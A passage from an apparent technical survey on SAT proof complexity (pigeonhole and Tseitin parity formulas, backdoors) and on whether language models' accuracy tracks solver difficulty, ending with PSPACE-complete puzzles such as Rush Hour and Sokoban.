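It is possible to prove how much work a solver must do on an unsatisfiable formula, because there is no solution it could find by luck. The usual measure is the number of clauses in the shortest resolution proof. A CDCL run on an unsatisfiable formula produces a resolution proof, so if even the shortest proof is long, the run must be long too, unless preprocessing helps. Buss and Nordström explain that this approach doesn't work for satisfiable formulas because it is very hard to rule out that a solver goes straight to a solution.

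The classic hard example is the pigeonhole principle. The formula encodes the false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. The variable p(i, j) means that pigeon i is in hole j. For each pigeon, one clause requires it to be in some hole. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause forbids both pigeons from being in that hole. As Nordström (2015) recounts in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof for these formulas has a length exponential in n. The formula for seven pigeons and six holes has only 42 variables and 133 clauses, but Satz needed 14,604 search nodes to solve it in the experiments of Kilby and colleagues. It needed an average of 380 nodes for random formulas with 50 variables.

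People find the same formula trivial because they count. The pigeon clauses require at least seven true variables, while the hole clauses allow at most six. The formula is also easy for a method that can add, but resolution cannot express a total, so it has to work through an exponential number of arrangements. The formula remains exponentially hard for resolution even when the number of pigeons is arbitrarily large.

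### Parity formulas on ladders and expanders

Tseitin formulas are based on parity, much as the pigeonhole formulas are based on counting. Each is built from a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Each edge is a variable, and each vertex has a label, 0 or 1. The clauses at a vertex require the number of true edges that meet there to be odd if the label is 1 and even if it is 0.

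The smallest example in Nordström's survey is a triangle with edges x, y and z and vertex labels 1, 0 and 0. The label 1 requires x and y to differ, while the other two require x = z and y = z, so the three can't all be satisfied. In any graph, adding up the number of true edges at each vertex counts every true edge twice, so the total must be even. If the labels add up to an odd number, the formula is therefore unsatisfiable. If the graph is connected, an even total guarantees a solution, so adding up the labels is enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

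The minimum length of a resolution proof depends on the shape of the graph. A ladder has two rails joined by rungs, so a cut between two neighboring rungs crosses only two edges, one on each rail. Adding up the constraints to the left of the cut cancels every edge that lies entirely on that side and leaves one parity constraint on the two cut edges, which takes two clauses to write. A proof can derive the two clauses for each cut from those for the previous cut until it reaches a contradiction at the far end, so its length grows in proportion to the length of the ladder.

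In an expander graph, the number of edges leaving any set of up to half the vertices is at least proportional to the size of the set. Halfway through the same procedure, the remaining parity constraint therefore covers a fixed share of all the edges. Writing a parity constraint on k variables takes 2^(k−1) clauses, so this proof becomes exponentially long. Urquhart showed in 1987 that every resolution proof of these formulas is exponentially long.

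The two graphs differ in treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Treewidth is 1 for a tree and 2 for a ladder, and it grows in proportion to the number of vertices for an expander. In regular resolution, a proof may not eliminate the same variable twice along any path, as in DPLL-style search. *Characterizing Tseitin-Formulas with Short Regular Resolution Refutations* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2023) proves that, when the number of edges at each vertex has a fixed limit, these formulas have polynomial-length regular proofs exactly when the treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of vertices.

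Ben-Sasson and Wigderson found a general link between the length of a resolution proof and its width, the number of literals in its longest clause. Let N be the size of the formula, with clauses of bounded length, and let w be the smallest width that any proof of its unsatisfiability can have. Then

length of the shortest proof ≥ exp(c · w² / N)

for some constant c > 0. In words, a formula with a short proof must also have a fairly narrow one. Expander formulas need a width proportional to N, which makes the exponent proportional to N and the proof exponentially long. If w is only about √N, the exponent stays constant and the bound is useless. In the other direction, a proof of width w needs no more than about n^w clauses for n variables, so ladder formulas, which have proofs of constant width, also have proofs of polynomial length.

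A large width doesn't always mean a long proof. Nordström gives the example of formulas encoding the claim that some finite ordered set has no smallest element. They require a width of about the cube root of N but have proofs of length proportional to N.

Ladder and expander formulas can have nearly the same size and density. With 40 vertices, an expander with three edges at each vertex gives 60 variables and 160 clauses, a density of 2.67, while a ladder gives 58 variables and 152 clauses, a density of 2.62. Verma (2026) ran the CDCL solver Glucose on both kinds in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* before giving such formulas to language models. At about 60 variables, the median was 5,550 conflicts for expanders and 117 for ladders. In the three smallest size groups, however, expanders took only about 3.5 times as many conflicts as ladders. The theorems describe how hardness grows with formula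 size, so a tester who uses small formulas has to measure the difference in hardness.

The match isn't perfect, because the four corners of the ladder have only two edges each, so their clauses have two literals. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (Chew, de Colnet and colleagues, 2024) describes a more closely matched pair. Both formulas encode the contradiction that the sum of n variables is both even and odd. Each half of the contradiction is split into a chain of small constraints, with extra variables that store the running parity. If both chains take the variables in the same order, a short proof can show step by step that their running parities agree. If one chain uses a random order, the length of the shortest resolution proof is almost certainly exponential in n.

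Both versions have exactly 3n − 6 variables and 8n − 16 clauses, each with three literals, so the density is always 8/3. In earlier experiments by Chew and Heule, CDCL solvers ran out of time on random orders at around n = 50 (144 variables and 384 clauses). Yet even the formulas with random orders have proofs of about n log n steps in DRAT, a stronger proof format that solvers use to record their work.

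### Using structure without guessing

A solver that finds a small backdoor is making sound use of the formula's structure rather than taking a shortcut, because it still covers every case that matters. If the formula has no small backdoor, the method is slower but does not give wrong answers.

On parity formulas, a system that uses the structure correctly can give the same answers as one that relies on a shortcut. The first might recover the graph from the clauses, check that it is connected and add up the labels. The second might have learned that formulas with this appearance are unsatisfiable. Both would answer correctly every time on a test made only of formulas with odd totals. A tester can tell them apart by changing one label. In the expander with 40 vertices, this flips the sign of one variable in four clauses and turns an unsatisfiable formula into one with 2²¹ (about two million)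 solutions. The system that adds the labels gets both formulas right, while the one that goes by appearance wrongly calls the second formula unsatisfiable.

Parity formulas are a poor test of search because a system that correctly solves a large one built on an expander graph has probably used algebra. Search by resolution would take exponentially long. A formula with a small backdoor, meaning a few variables that make the rest easy to solve once they are set, requires more search because the system still has to find those variables and try their values.

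### Backdoor size as a dial

A test could therefore keep the number of variables, the number of clauses and the clause length fixed while varying the size of the smallest strong backdoor. Each extra backdoor variable doubles the maximum number of cases to check, which is 2^k for a backdoor of size k.

One way to build such formulas is to choose k free variables and define every other variable as the parity of two earlier ones. Each definition takes four clauses with three literals. The tester then adds random three-literal clauses until the formula reaches its planned length. Once the k free variables have values, propagation computes all the others and shows whether any clause fails, so those k variables are a strong backdoor. With 50 variables and 213 clauses in total, the numbers work out as follows:

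| Free variables (k) | Defining clauses | Random clauses | Cases to try | Expected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 33 | 32 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 160 | 53 | 1,024 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 140 | 73 | 32,768 | 1.9 |

The density is 4.26 in every row, but the expected number of solutions rises with k. The tester therefore has to select equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each value of k, or k would become a cue to the answer. A system could still work out k from the text, because the groups of four defining clauses remain visible after shuffling, but this does no harm as long as k is unrelated to the answer.

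A formula built this way might have a smaller backdoor than the one the tester put in. A strong backdoor remains one when variables are added, so for k = 5 the tester only needs to check the 230,300 sets of four variables. Each set has at most 16 combinations of values, so the check takes under four million quick runs of the sub-solver. For k = 10, it could take more than a trillion runs, and the tester would have to measure how much work the solver does instead. That measurement is useful for smaller k too, because Kilby and colleagues found that strong backdoor size explained only about a fifth of the variation in hardness among their satisfiable formulas with 50 variables. Comparing averages over many formulas at each k would make backdoor size a more reliable way to control hardness.

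A system that relies on surface cues should do about equally badly at every backdoor size k. One that searches should do well at small k and then decline as 2^k outgrows its budget, with its working getting longer before the decline. Errors at k = 1 or 2 would suggest trouble with propagation, since there is hardly anything to search. Verma's experiment with language models also kept density nearly constant, but it varied proof length rather than backdoor size.

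The tester could also give the system each formula twice, once with a list of the backdoor variables and once without. The list should help a system that searches but not one that guesses from density. If a system does well only with the list, it can work through cases once it knows the backdoor variables but has trouble finding them.

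## Do language models fail where solvers struggle?

The amount of work a solver does on a formula helps in designing a test for a language model only if the model has trouble with the same formulas. Experiments that vary clause density suggest that it does, because the model's accuracy drops near the satisfiability threshold. An experiment that held density almost constant and varied the amount of solver work found no consistent effect on accuracy.

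### Accuracy near the threshold

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) generated 60,000 random 3-SAT formulas with three to ten variables and densities from 1 to 11, and tested models on about 6,000 of them. They presented the formulas in two formats, as restaurant orders and as lists of clauses in which −4 stands for the negation of variable 4. In the decision version of the task, the model only had to say whether the formula was satisfiable. In the search version, it had to give a satisfying assignment, or an empty answer if it concluded there was none.

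The paper's main model in 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo. On the search version, it did well at low and high densities, but its accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. Five other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, also got worse as the density approached the threshold and didn't recover beyond it. The paper concluded that language models are "incapable of performing true reasoning".

The 2025 revision softened that conclusion because of one new model, DeepSeek R1. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers. On a sample of about 5,000 formulas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 again fell to about 10% accuracy near the threshold. R1 had trouble there too, but was still more accurate near the threshold than the other models were on easy formulas. Hazra and colleagues wrote that R1 "shows signs of having learned the underlying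 reasoning".

They think the other models rely on cues such as the length of the formula, since long formulas are usually unsatisfiable. These cues help little near the threshold, so a model has to combine many steps of assigning, checking and backtracking, and most models did this badly. Misreading the restaurant orders probably doesn't explain the failures, because when GPT-4 Turbo only translated the orders into clauses and a solver did the rest, accuracy was close to 100% at every density.

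### How DeepSeek R1 searched

Hazra and colleagues read the reasoning that R1 and GPT-4o wrote out and compared it with known search algorithms. R1 looked for clauses with a single literal and for variables that appear with only one sign. It preferred variables that occur often, followed the consequences of each choice, and backtracked after a conflict, sometimes undoing several choices at once. GPT-4o went through the clauses once, setting variables to satisfy each in turn. When it reached a clause it couldn't satisfy, it declared the formula unsatisfiable.

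One of their examples shows how R1's search can go wrong. The formula has ten variables and 30 clauses, and making variable 7 true and all the others false satisfies it. Both models answered that it was unsatisfiable. At one point R1 had set variable 7 to true and variables 9 and 10 to false, and it then tried setting variable 4 to false, all of which matches this solution. But it concluded from the clause ¬10 ∨ 5 ∨ 4 that variable 5 had to be true, even though ¬10 already satisfied the clause. Another clause requires variable 5 to be false when 7 is true and 4 is false, so the mistake produced a false contradiction in a branch that contains a solution.

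This formula has a density of 3, well below the threshold, and doesn't take much search. R1 failed because it got a step wrong, which a correctly written solver never does. A formula's difficulty for a solver is measured in steps, but a model's accuracy also depends on how reliably it carries out each one. If each step is right with probability 0.99, a search of 10 steps has no mistakes 90% of the time, and a search of 200 steps only 13% of the time. A model that does search but occasionally makes mistakes would therefore also do worse on formulas that need more search.

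R1 also sometimes stopped before exploring the whole search tree, skipped a clause, or kept using a variable's value after backtracking had withdrawn it. Its search was less orderly on the restaurant orders than on lists of clauses. Hazra and colleagues suspect that all the models' training data covered SAT solving, because the models used terms such as DPLL without prompting, although the test formulas were new. A model could have learned to write in the style of a solver, and its written working may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

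The solver's running time peaked near the threshold and then fell, while R1's output got longer as density rose and stayed long beyond the threshold. Hazra and colleagues attribute this to R1 trying several strategies before answering that a formula had no solution. Denser formulas also contain more clauses, so R1 may have written more simply because its input was longer.

### Other explanations for the dip

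A model can produce an easy-hard-easy curve by guessing at low densities and giving up at high ones. Hazra and colleagues print an answer in which the model wrote that a formula with ten variables and 49 clauses was unfeasible to solve by hand, then returned an empty answer. The formula is unsatisfiable, so the empty answer is correct. Proving this takes four short branches, which try both values of variable 4 and then both values of variable 7 or variable 3. A model that gives up on every long formula gets nearly full marks at high densities because almost no formulas there are satisfiable.

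At low densities, guessing works fairly well because many assignments satisfy the formula. On average, a fraction (7/8)^m of assignments satisfy a formula with m clauses. For ten variables, that is about 26% at a density of 1 and 0.3% at a density of 4.3. Hazra and colleagues found that most models did better on formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments, both near the threshold and away from it. R1's accuracy didn't depend on this share, and this is better evidence of search than R1's overall score is.

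The share of assignments that work also varies between formulas of the same density. A three-variable formula with 13 clauses has a density of 4.3 too, but on average about 18% of its assignments satisfy it. A curve that pools formulas with three to ten variables therefore mixes some that a guess often solves with others that it almost never does.

The threshold is higher for such small formulas. With three variables, only eight different clauses exist, and the formula is unsatisfiable only if all eight appear in it. If the generator draws clauses independently, as this one did, that becomes more likely than not at 20 clauses, a density of 6.7. At a density of 4, about 91% of three-variable formulas are still satisfiable. About a third of the formulas in the data set had only three to five variables, so they had at most 32 assignments to check.

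The results for 2-SAT are harder to reconcile with the idea that models fail where solvers struggle. Most models' accuracy also dipped near the 2-SAT threshold, at a density of 1. But 2-SAT is easy at every density, so the dip doesn't correspond to a peak in solver effort. It does coincide with the point where density is least useful for predicting the answer, and where satisfiable formulas have few solutions. R1 was nearly perfect on 2-SAT and showed no dip.

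Finally, R1 can't be compared directly with the other models, because it could write up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of working, while the others were limited to 8,000 to 16,000 for the whole answer. The dip may also depend on how the tester selects formulas, since Zhang and colleagues found no dip at the threshold when they used matched pairs.

### Formulas with equal density and different solver cost

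In July 2026, Verma published an experiment designed to separate density from solver effort. It used the parity formulas built on ladder and expander graphs. The two kinds have nearly the same density, but the solver Glucose averaged 51 times as many conflicts on the largest expanders as on the largest ladders. The larger expanders were also harder for five other solvers.

Three models then judged 243 formulas each and gave only a verdict. There were 60 formulas of each of the four main types, plus three pigeonhole formulas. This is how often each model was right:

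| Formulas | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density about 3 | Satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Random, density about 6 | Unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Expander | Unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | Unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Pigeonhole (3 formulas) | Unsatisfiable | 100% | 33% | 100% |

If formulas that are harder for solvers were also harder for language models, all three models should have done better on ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 percentage points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. These opposite effects mostly cancel out, so the pooled difference is only 1.7 points in favor of ladders. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were slightly more likely to be right when Glucose had hit more conflicts, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

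Density doesn't explain the answers either. A system that called every formula above the threshold unsatisfiable would have got all the random formulas right, because half had a density of about 3 and the other half about 6. Llama 4 got all the satisfiable ones right but all the unsatisfiable ones wrong. Random formulas with a density of 6 were among the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, but every model did badly on them.

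These results are good evidence against assuming that solver cost predicts a model's accuracy. They are much weaker evidence that solver cost can't predict it, mainly because the models seem to have solved very few of the formulas. Random guessing would give 50% in every row of the table. On the three large groups of unsatisfiable formulas, only one of the nine model scores is higher than that, Llama 4's 53% on expanders. All the ladder and expander formulas are unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is how often it answers "unsatisfiable". A model that isn't searching has no search cost to measure, and its answers may depend on how the formulas look.

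The accuracy results also come from small formulas, with 12 to 30 variables, where solver effort differs by far less than 51-fold. Verma couldn't compare accuracy on the larger formulas because models get almost none of them right.

With 60 formulas in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more in a single model. Pooling the three models makes smaller differences detectable, but the pooled result is still compatible with anything from about 8 points in favor of expanders to 12 in favor of ladders. The three are ordinary chat models, without R1's training in long written reasoning. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no usable verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas, so Verma left it out of the main results. Verma is an independent researcher who worked alone, and the experiment would be worth repeating with models that can solve more of the formulas.

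### Renaming the variables

Verma also tested whether accuracy depends on how a formula is written, using five pigeonhole formulas, for three to seven holes, each in its standard form and in 15 scrambled versions. Scrambling renames the variables and reorders the clauses and the literals within them. It doesn't change whether the formula is satisfiable or how long its shortest resolution proof is, because renaming the variables in a proof of one version gives a proof of the other.

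Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions right but only 6.7% of the scrambled ones. Llama 4 got none of the standard versions right and 6.7% of the scrambled ones. Scrambling, which doesn't change proof length, therefore affected Llama 3.3 far more than the difference between ladders and expanders did.

Llama 3.3 probably got the pigeonhole formula right partly because it recognized the usual layout and knew the answer. To test this, Verma gave it 48 satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. It wrongly called 19% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. A model that went only by the layout would have got many more of the 48 wrong.

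Models can be sensitive to the form of easy problems too. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested reasoning models on several families of 2-SAT formulas, all of which are easy for a solver. Accuracy varied sharply within and between families, even when the formulas were the same size. A tester studying whether solver effort matters should therefore present each formula in several scrambled versions and average the results. Otherwise, the tester could mistake an effect of layout for an effect of hardness.

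### Unsatisfiable formulas and proof length

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, argue that proof length is the right measure of difficulty for unsatisfiable formulas. Most tests vary the number of clauses instead. *SATBench* (2025), for example, turns formulas into stories and makes them harder by adding clauses, which also makes them longer. Jiang and Cai compared parity formulas built on different graphs and found that models did much better on some formulas than on others with the same number of clauses.

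This looks like the effect that Verma didn't find, but the two experiments controlled for different things. Verma writes that Jiang and Cai's formulas had the same number of clauses but differed in number of variables, text length and clause length. Jiang and Cai also compared whole families of formulas, and left for future work the question of whether the work a solver needs predicts the result on individual formulas. Their results show that clause count is a poor measure of difficulty, but they don't show that proof length causes the difference.

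Jiang and Cai also found that models often strongly prefer one of the two answers, and that overall accuracy can hide this. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports a similar preference in Llama3-70B, which at the hardest levels was right on 53% of the satisfiable formulas and 16% of the unsatisfiable ones. It called 80% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. *Generating Domain Specific Natural Language SAT Reasoning Datasets* reports that GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, also leaned towards calling texts logically consistent, which is equivalent to calling a formula satisfiable.

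A preference this strong makes any effect of proof length hard to detect. If a model outputs "satisfiable" 80% of the time regardless of the formula, its accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas is 20%, whether the shortest proof has ten steps or a million. The tester first needs a model that can distinguish satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas, and can then check whether it distinguishes them less well when proofs are long.

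### Evidence from puzzles

The clearest signs that problems requiring more solver work are also harder for language models come from puzzles that require a full solution. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so lucky guesses are rare on all but the smallest. The researchers translated each puzzle for the solver Z3, ran it 32 times and used the average number of conflicts to measure difficulty.

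Accuracy fell steeply as conflicts increased, and most models solved few puzzles that took Z3 more than about 20 conflicts. In these early 2025 results, the reasoning model o1 solved 81% of all the puzzles and 42.5% of the largest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without reasoning training, solved 36% of all the puzzles and 1% of the largest. However, the puzzles ranged from two houses with two attributes each, which allow 4 possible grids, to six houses with six attributes each, which allow about 10¹⁷. The larger puzzles therefore had more conflicts, but they were also longer and gave models more opportunities for mistakes.

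Sudoku avoids this problem because the grid always has 81 cells. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned to solve Sudoku from examples. The researchers rated each puzzle by the average number of guesses another program needed to solve it. The transformer solved almost all the puzzles that needed few guesses, and its accuracy fell as the number of guesses rose. It had learned from solutions that listed the cells in the order a solver filled them, so it may have picked up a similar method. A general language model might solve Sudoku differently.

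*MathConstraint* (2026) shows that solver time can reflect how hard a whole test is for language models but still be a poor predictor of how hard each problem is. It generates an easier and a harder set of combinatorial problems, with median solver times of 0.20 and 2.52 seconds. In May 2026, leading models working without tools solved 72.6% to 87.6% of the easier set but only 18.5% to 66.9% of the harder one. Within the harder set, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of solver time was only −0.15, so solver time accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

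Part of the reason may be that solver time is noisy, since a lucky early choice can greatly shorten a run. The harder set was also generated with larger parameter values, so it differs from the easier one in more than solver time. A tester can therefore make a test harder for models by choosing settings that slow down a solver, but the problems in it that take the solver longest may not be the hardest for models.

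### The length of the working

A model might spend more effort on formulas that are hard for a solver even if it still gets them wrong. The usual measure of effort is the number of tokens it writes. Lin and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per Z3 conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. Beyond 30 conflicts, the amount leveled off. *SMTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, among puzzles of the same size, the outputs of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also generally got longer as solver conflicts increased.

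Verma found no such relationship on formulas. Expanders are harder for solvers than ladders, but the median length of Llama 3.3's answers was 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders. Llama 4 wrote less on expanders, and Mistral Large 3 showed no clear difference. Verma tested one reasoning model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Its median was 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders. On larger formulas and with twice the limit, it wrote somewhat more on expanders, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

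These numbers give no sign that Nemotron worked through the formulas the way Glucose does. At o1-preview's rate of 400 tokens per conflict, a 22-variable ladder with 33 conflicts would take about 13,000 tokens, and a 24-variable expander with 113 conflicts would take about 45,000, nearly three times the limit. This comparison is rough because the rate comes from another model and another kind of problem, but such a large difference should have been visible.

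Nemotron wrote most on the random unsatisfiable formulas. It reached the limit on all 28 of those for which it gave a verdict, although they are easy for Glucose. They are much longer than the parity formulas. With 24 variables, a random formula has about 144 clauses and an expander formula has 64. The extra length may affect a model that has to reread the clauses at every step more than a solver that looks them up instantly.

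Token counts also become misleading when a model stops early on puzzles it fails to solve. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on five puzzles of each type at each of four difficulty levels. On Galaxies, which involves dividing a grid into symmetrical regions, GPT-5 solved all five puzzles at the lowest level, using about 9,000 tokens on average. At the next level, it solved two and used about 21,000. At the highest level, it solved none and used only about 5,400. On another puzzle, Light Up, its token use rose with each level, although it also solved none of the hardest puzzles.

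*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found a similar drop on mathematics problems. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest level and 73,900 on the hardest. A model that searches up to a point and then gives up can therefore write less on the hardest problems than on moderately hard ones. Comparing token counts only on solved problems would avoid this, as long as the model solves enough of the hard ones.

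### What would show that solver hardness carries over

The experiments disagree partly because they tested different things. In the experiments where solver cost seemed to matter, the model usually had to produce a solution, and it was often a reasoning model that could solve a good share of the problems. In the others, chat models gave verdicts on formulas, and most of the verdicts were wrong. No study has combined reasoning models that succeed fairly often, full solutions, and formulas that differ in solver cost but in little else. None of the scores above come from models released in autumn 2026, which could matter because R1's results overturned the 2024 paper's conclusion within about a year.

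Random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables and 213 clauses would be a good starting point, because they all have the same density and nearly the same length. The tester could take a large sample of satisfiable formulas, run several solvers on each with many random seeds, and compare the model's performance on the quarters with the lowest and highest median solving effort. The two groups should have similar numbers of solutions, since most language models in the experiments of Hazra and colleagues did better on formulas with many solutions. Each formula should appear in several scrambled versions, and the model should have to give a satisfying assignment. It should not be able to run code, because it could then use a solver.

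A test like this needs more formulas than Verma used. If the model solves about half of them, reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes roughly 400 formulas in each group. If the model solves nearly all or nearly none, even a large sample won't show much, and the tester should change the number of variables.

Lower accuracy on the formulas that are harder for solvers would show that, for that kind of formula, they are also harder for that model. Repeating the test with different token limits would help show why. A model that searches should finish the easier formulas within a small limit, so raising the limit should help mostly on the harder ones. If more tokens help equally on both, the model may be using them to correct slips or reread the clauses. Verma didn't vary the limit on the same formulas, so we can't tell from that experiment which explanation is right.

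For unsatisfiable formulas, the parity chains described by Chew and colleagues are a closer match than ladders and expanders, because the versions with short and long resolution proofs have exactly the same size and clause length. As the formulas grow, a model that works like a CDCL solver should do much worse on the random orders, which make the proofs long. A model that uses the fact that both chains add up the same variables would do about equally well on both versions, because resolution can't imitate that method efficiently.

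## What do PSPACE-hard puzzles add to the test?

A solution to a SAT formula is a list of values, one per variable, and a solver can set them in any order. In puzzles such as Sokoban and Rush Hour, the solution is a sequence of moves, each move changes which moves are possible next, and the sequence can be far longer than the description of the puzzle. Both puzzles are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are in PSPACE and as hard as any problem there. They can test whether a system plans ahead, but a tester should not assume that a long solution requires a hard search.

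### Formulas with an opponent

The standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula has "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃) in front of each variable. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching, in Rocq* (2026) gives two examples. The formula ∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) is true, because setting y to true works for both values of x. The formula ∀x ∃y (x) is false, because it fails when x is false, whatever the value of y. SAT is the special case in which every quantifier is "there exists".

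A quantified formula works like a game in which an opponent sets the ∀ variables and the player sets the ∃ variables, in the order of the quantifiers. The satisfiable four-variable formula that illustrated DPLL has three solutions, all with a and d false and with b and c not both true. If the quantifiers are ∀b ∃c ∃a ∃d, the player wins by setting c, a and d to false. If ∃c becomes ∀c, the opponent wins by making b and c both true. The two versions form a matched pair with the same clauses and opposite answers, so a system that uses only the clauses will get one of them wrong.

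A program can evaluate these formulas by trying both values of the first variable and evaluating the rest of the formula each time. For ∃, at least one value has to succeed, and for ∀, both do. The program stores only the current values, so it needs little memory, but it may take about 2ⁿ steps for n variables. Certificates can also be long, because a winning strategy written out in full contains a reply to every combination of the opponent's choices, and 20 ∀ variables allow about a million combinations.

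### How a traffic jam encodes a formula

In Rush Hour, cars and trucks on a crowded grid slide only forwards and backwards, and the player has to free one of them. In Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked cells, one box at a time. Culberson proved in 1998 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and Flake and Baum proved the same for Rush Hour in 2002. Sliding-block puzzles in general had been an open problem since Martin Gardner drew attention to them in the 1960s, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Generalized Common Shape Puzzles* (2023). Hearn and Demaine, in *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems*, settled it with a method that also gives a simpler proof for Rush Hour:

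1. They start with a network of arrows between junctions. Each arrow has a weight of 1 or 2, and the arrows pointing into a junction must have a total weight of at least 2. A move reverses one arrow without breaking this rule. At a junction with weights 1, 1 and 2, the heavy arrow can point out only while both light ones point in, so the junction acts as an "and". At a junction with three arrows of weight 2, one can point out as long as another points in, so the junction acts as an "or".
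2. They turn a quantified formula into such a network. Each variable gets a switch that locks its value while the rest of the formula is tested. The switch for a ∀ variable also has one bit of memory, and it lets a success signal through only after the rest of the formula has held with the variable false and then again with the variable true. One particular arrow can be reversed exactly when the formula is true.
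3. They build the junctions out of cars. In the "and" junction, two cars at the edge have to slide out before three cars inside can move, and only then can a car on another side slide in. The target car can escape exactly when that particular arrow can be reversed.

This construction also shows why solutions can be exponentially long. Whenever an outer switch changes its value, the memory of the ∀ switches inside it resets, so k ∀ variables force 2^k rounds of testing. Twenty such variables require more than a million rounds, on a board whose size grows only polynomially with the formula. Unless NP and PSPACE are equal, some solvable boards have no solution of polynomial length. If they all had one, it would serve as a short certificate, and Rush Hour would be in NP.

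### Moves that cannot be undone

A Sokoban player can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If the corner isn't a goal, the puzzle is lost. *PACE* (2026) contrasts these deadlocks with sliding-tile puzzles, in which every mistake is reversible. Irreversible moves aren't necessary for PSPACE-completeness, since Rush Hour is PSPACE-complete and its cars can always slide back.

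Sokoban's irreversible pushes matter for a test when the system has to play one move at a time. A program that searches in its own memory can try a push, see that it fails and undo it, as DPLL undoes a variable assignment. A system playing on the real board can't do this, so it has to look ahead before it pushes. A tester could give the same boards with and without an undo command. If a system does well only with the command, it may be able to recover from bad pushes but not foresee them.

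### Hard puzzles with easy boards

PSPACE-completeness describes how hard a puzzle gets as its boards grow, so no single board is PSPACE-complete. A 4 × 4 Sokoban board with one box has at most 16 × 15 = 240 positions, and a program can check all of them instantly. A 10 × 10 board with four boxes has at most about 376 million positions, which an ordinary computer can still check.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 55 boards, all in this range. The model solved seven of them (12.7%), a result that is now only of historical interest. The paper also notes that in two other popular planning domains, Blocksworld (restacking blocks) and Logistics (delivering packages), a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a plan exists.

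Small changes to the rules can greatly change a puzzle's complexity. Hearn and Demaine proved that sliding-block puzzles are PSPACE-hard even if every piece is a 1 × 2 domino, whereas a simple polynomial-time algorithm handles 1 × 1 pieces. Large boards can also be easy. For example, if a Sokoban board is a single long corridor with one box, the player only has to keep walking.

### Long solutions without search

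In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. But the player never has to search, because every other move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg in the same circular order, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk.

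In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of one actor and one agent must cross a river in a small boat. An actor may never be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A group of complete pairs always obeys this rule, so with a boat for four people, two pairs can cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings this way, again without any search. The method fails with a boat for three, because two complete pairs don't fit.

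| Puzzle | Moves | Positions, at most | Simple rule for the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 | 128 | No |
| Sokoban, one box in a 50-cell corridor | about 50 | 1,225 | Keep going |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 6,561 | Alternate the smallest disk with the only other legal move |
| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for 4 | 197 | 3 × 10⁶⁰ | Two pairs over, one back |

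Neither the number of moves nor the number of positions shows how much search a puzzle needs. A system that follows the rule on the largest puzzle in the table is making valid use of the puzzle's structure, because the rule holds for every number of pairs.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

This distinction was central to a public argument in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and two other puzzles. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, about eight disks for Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity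 thresholds".

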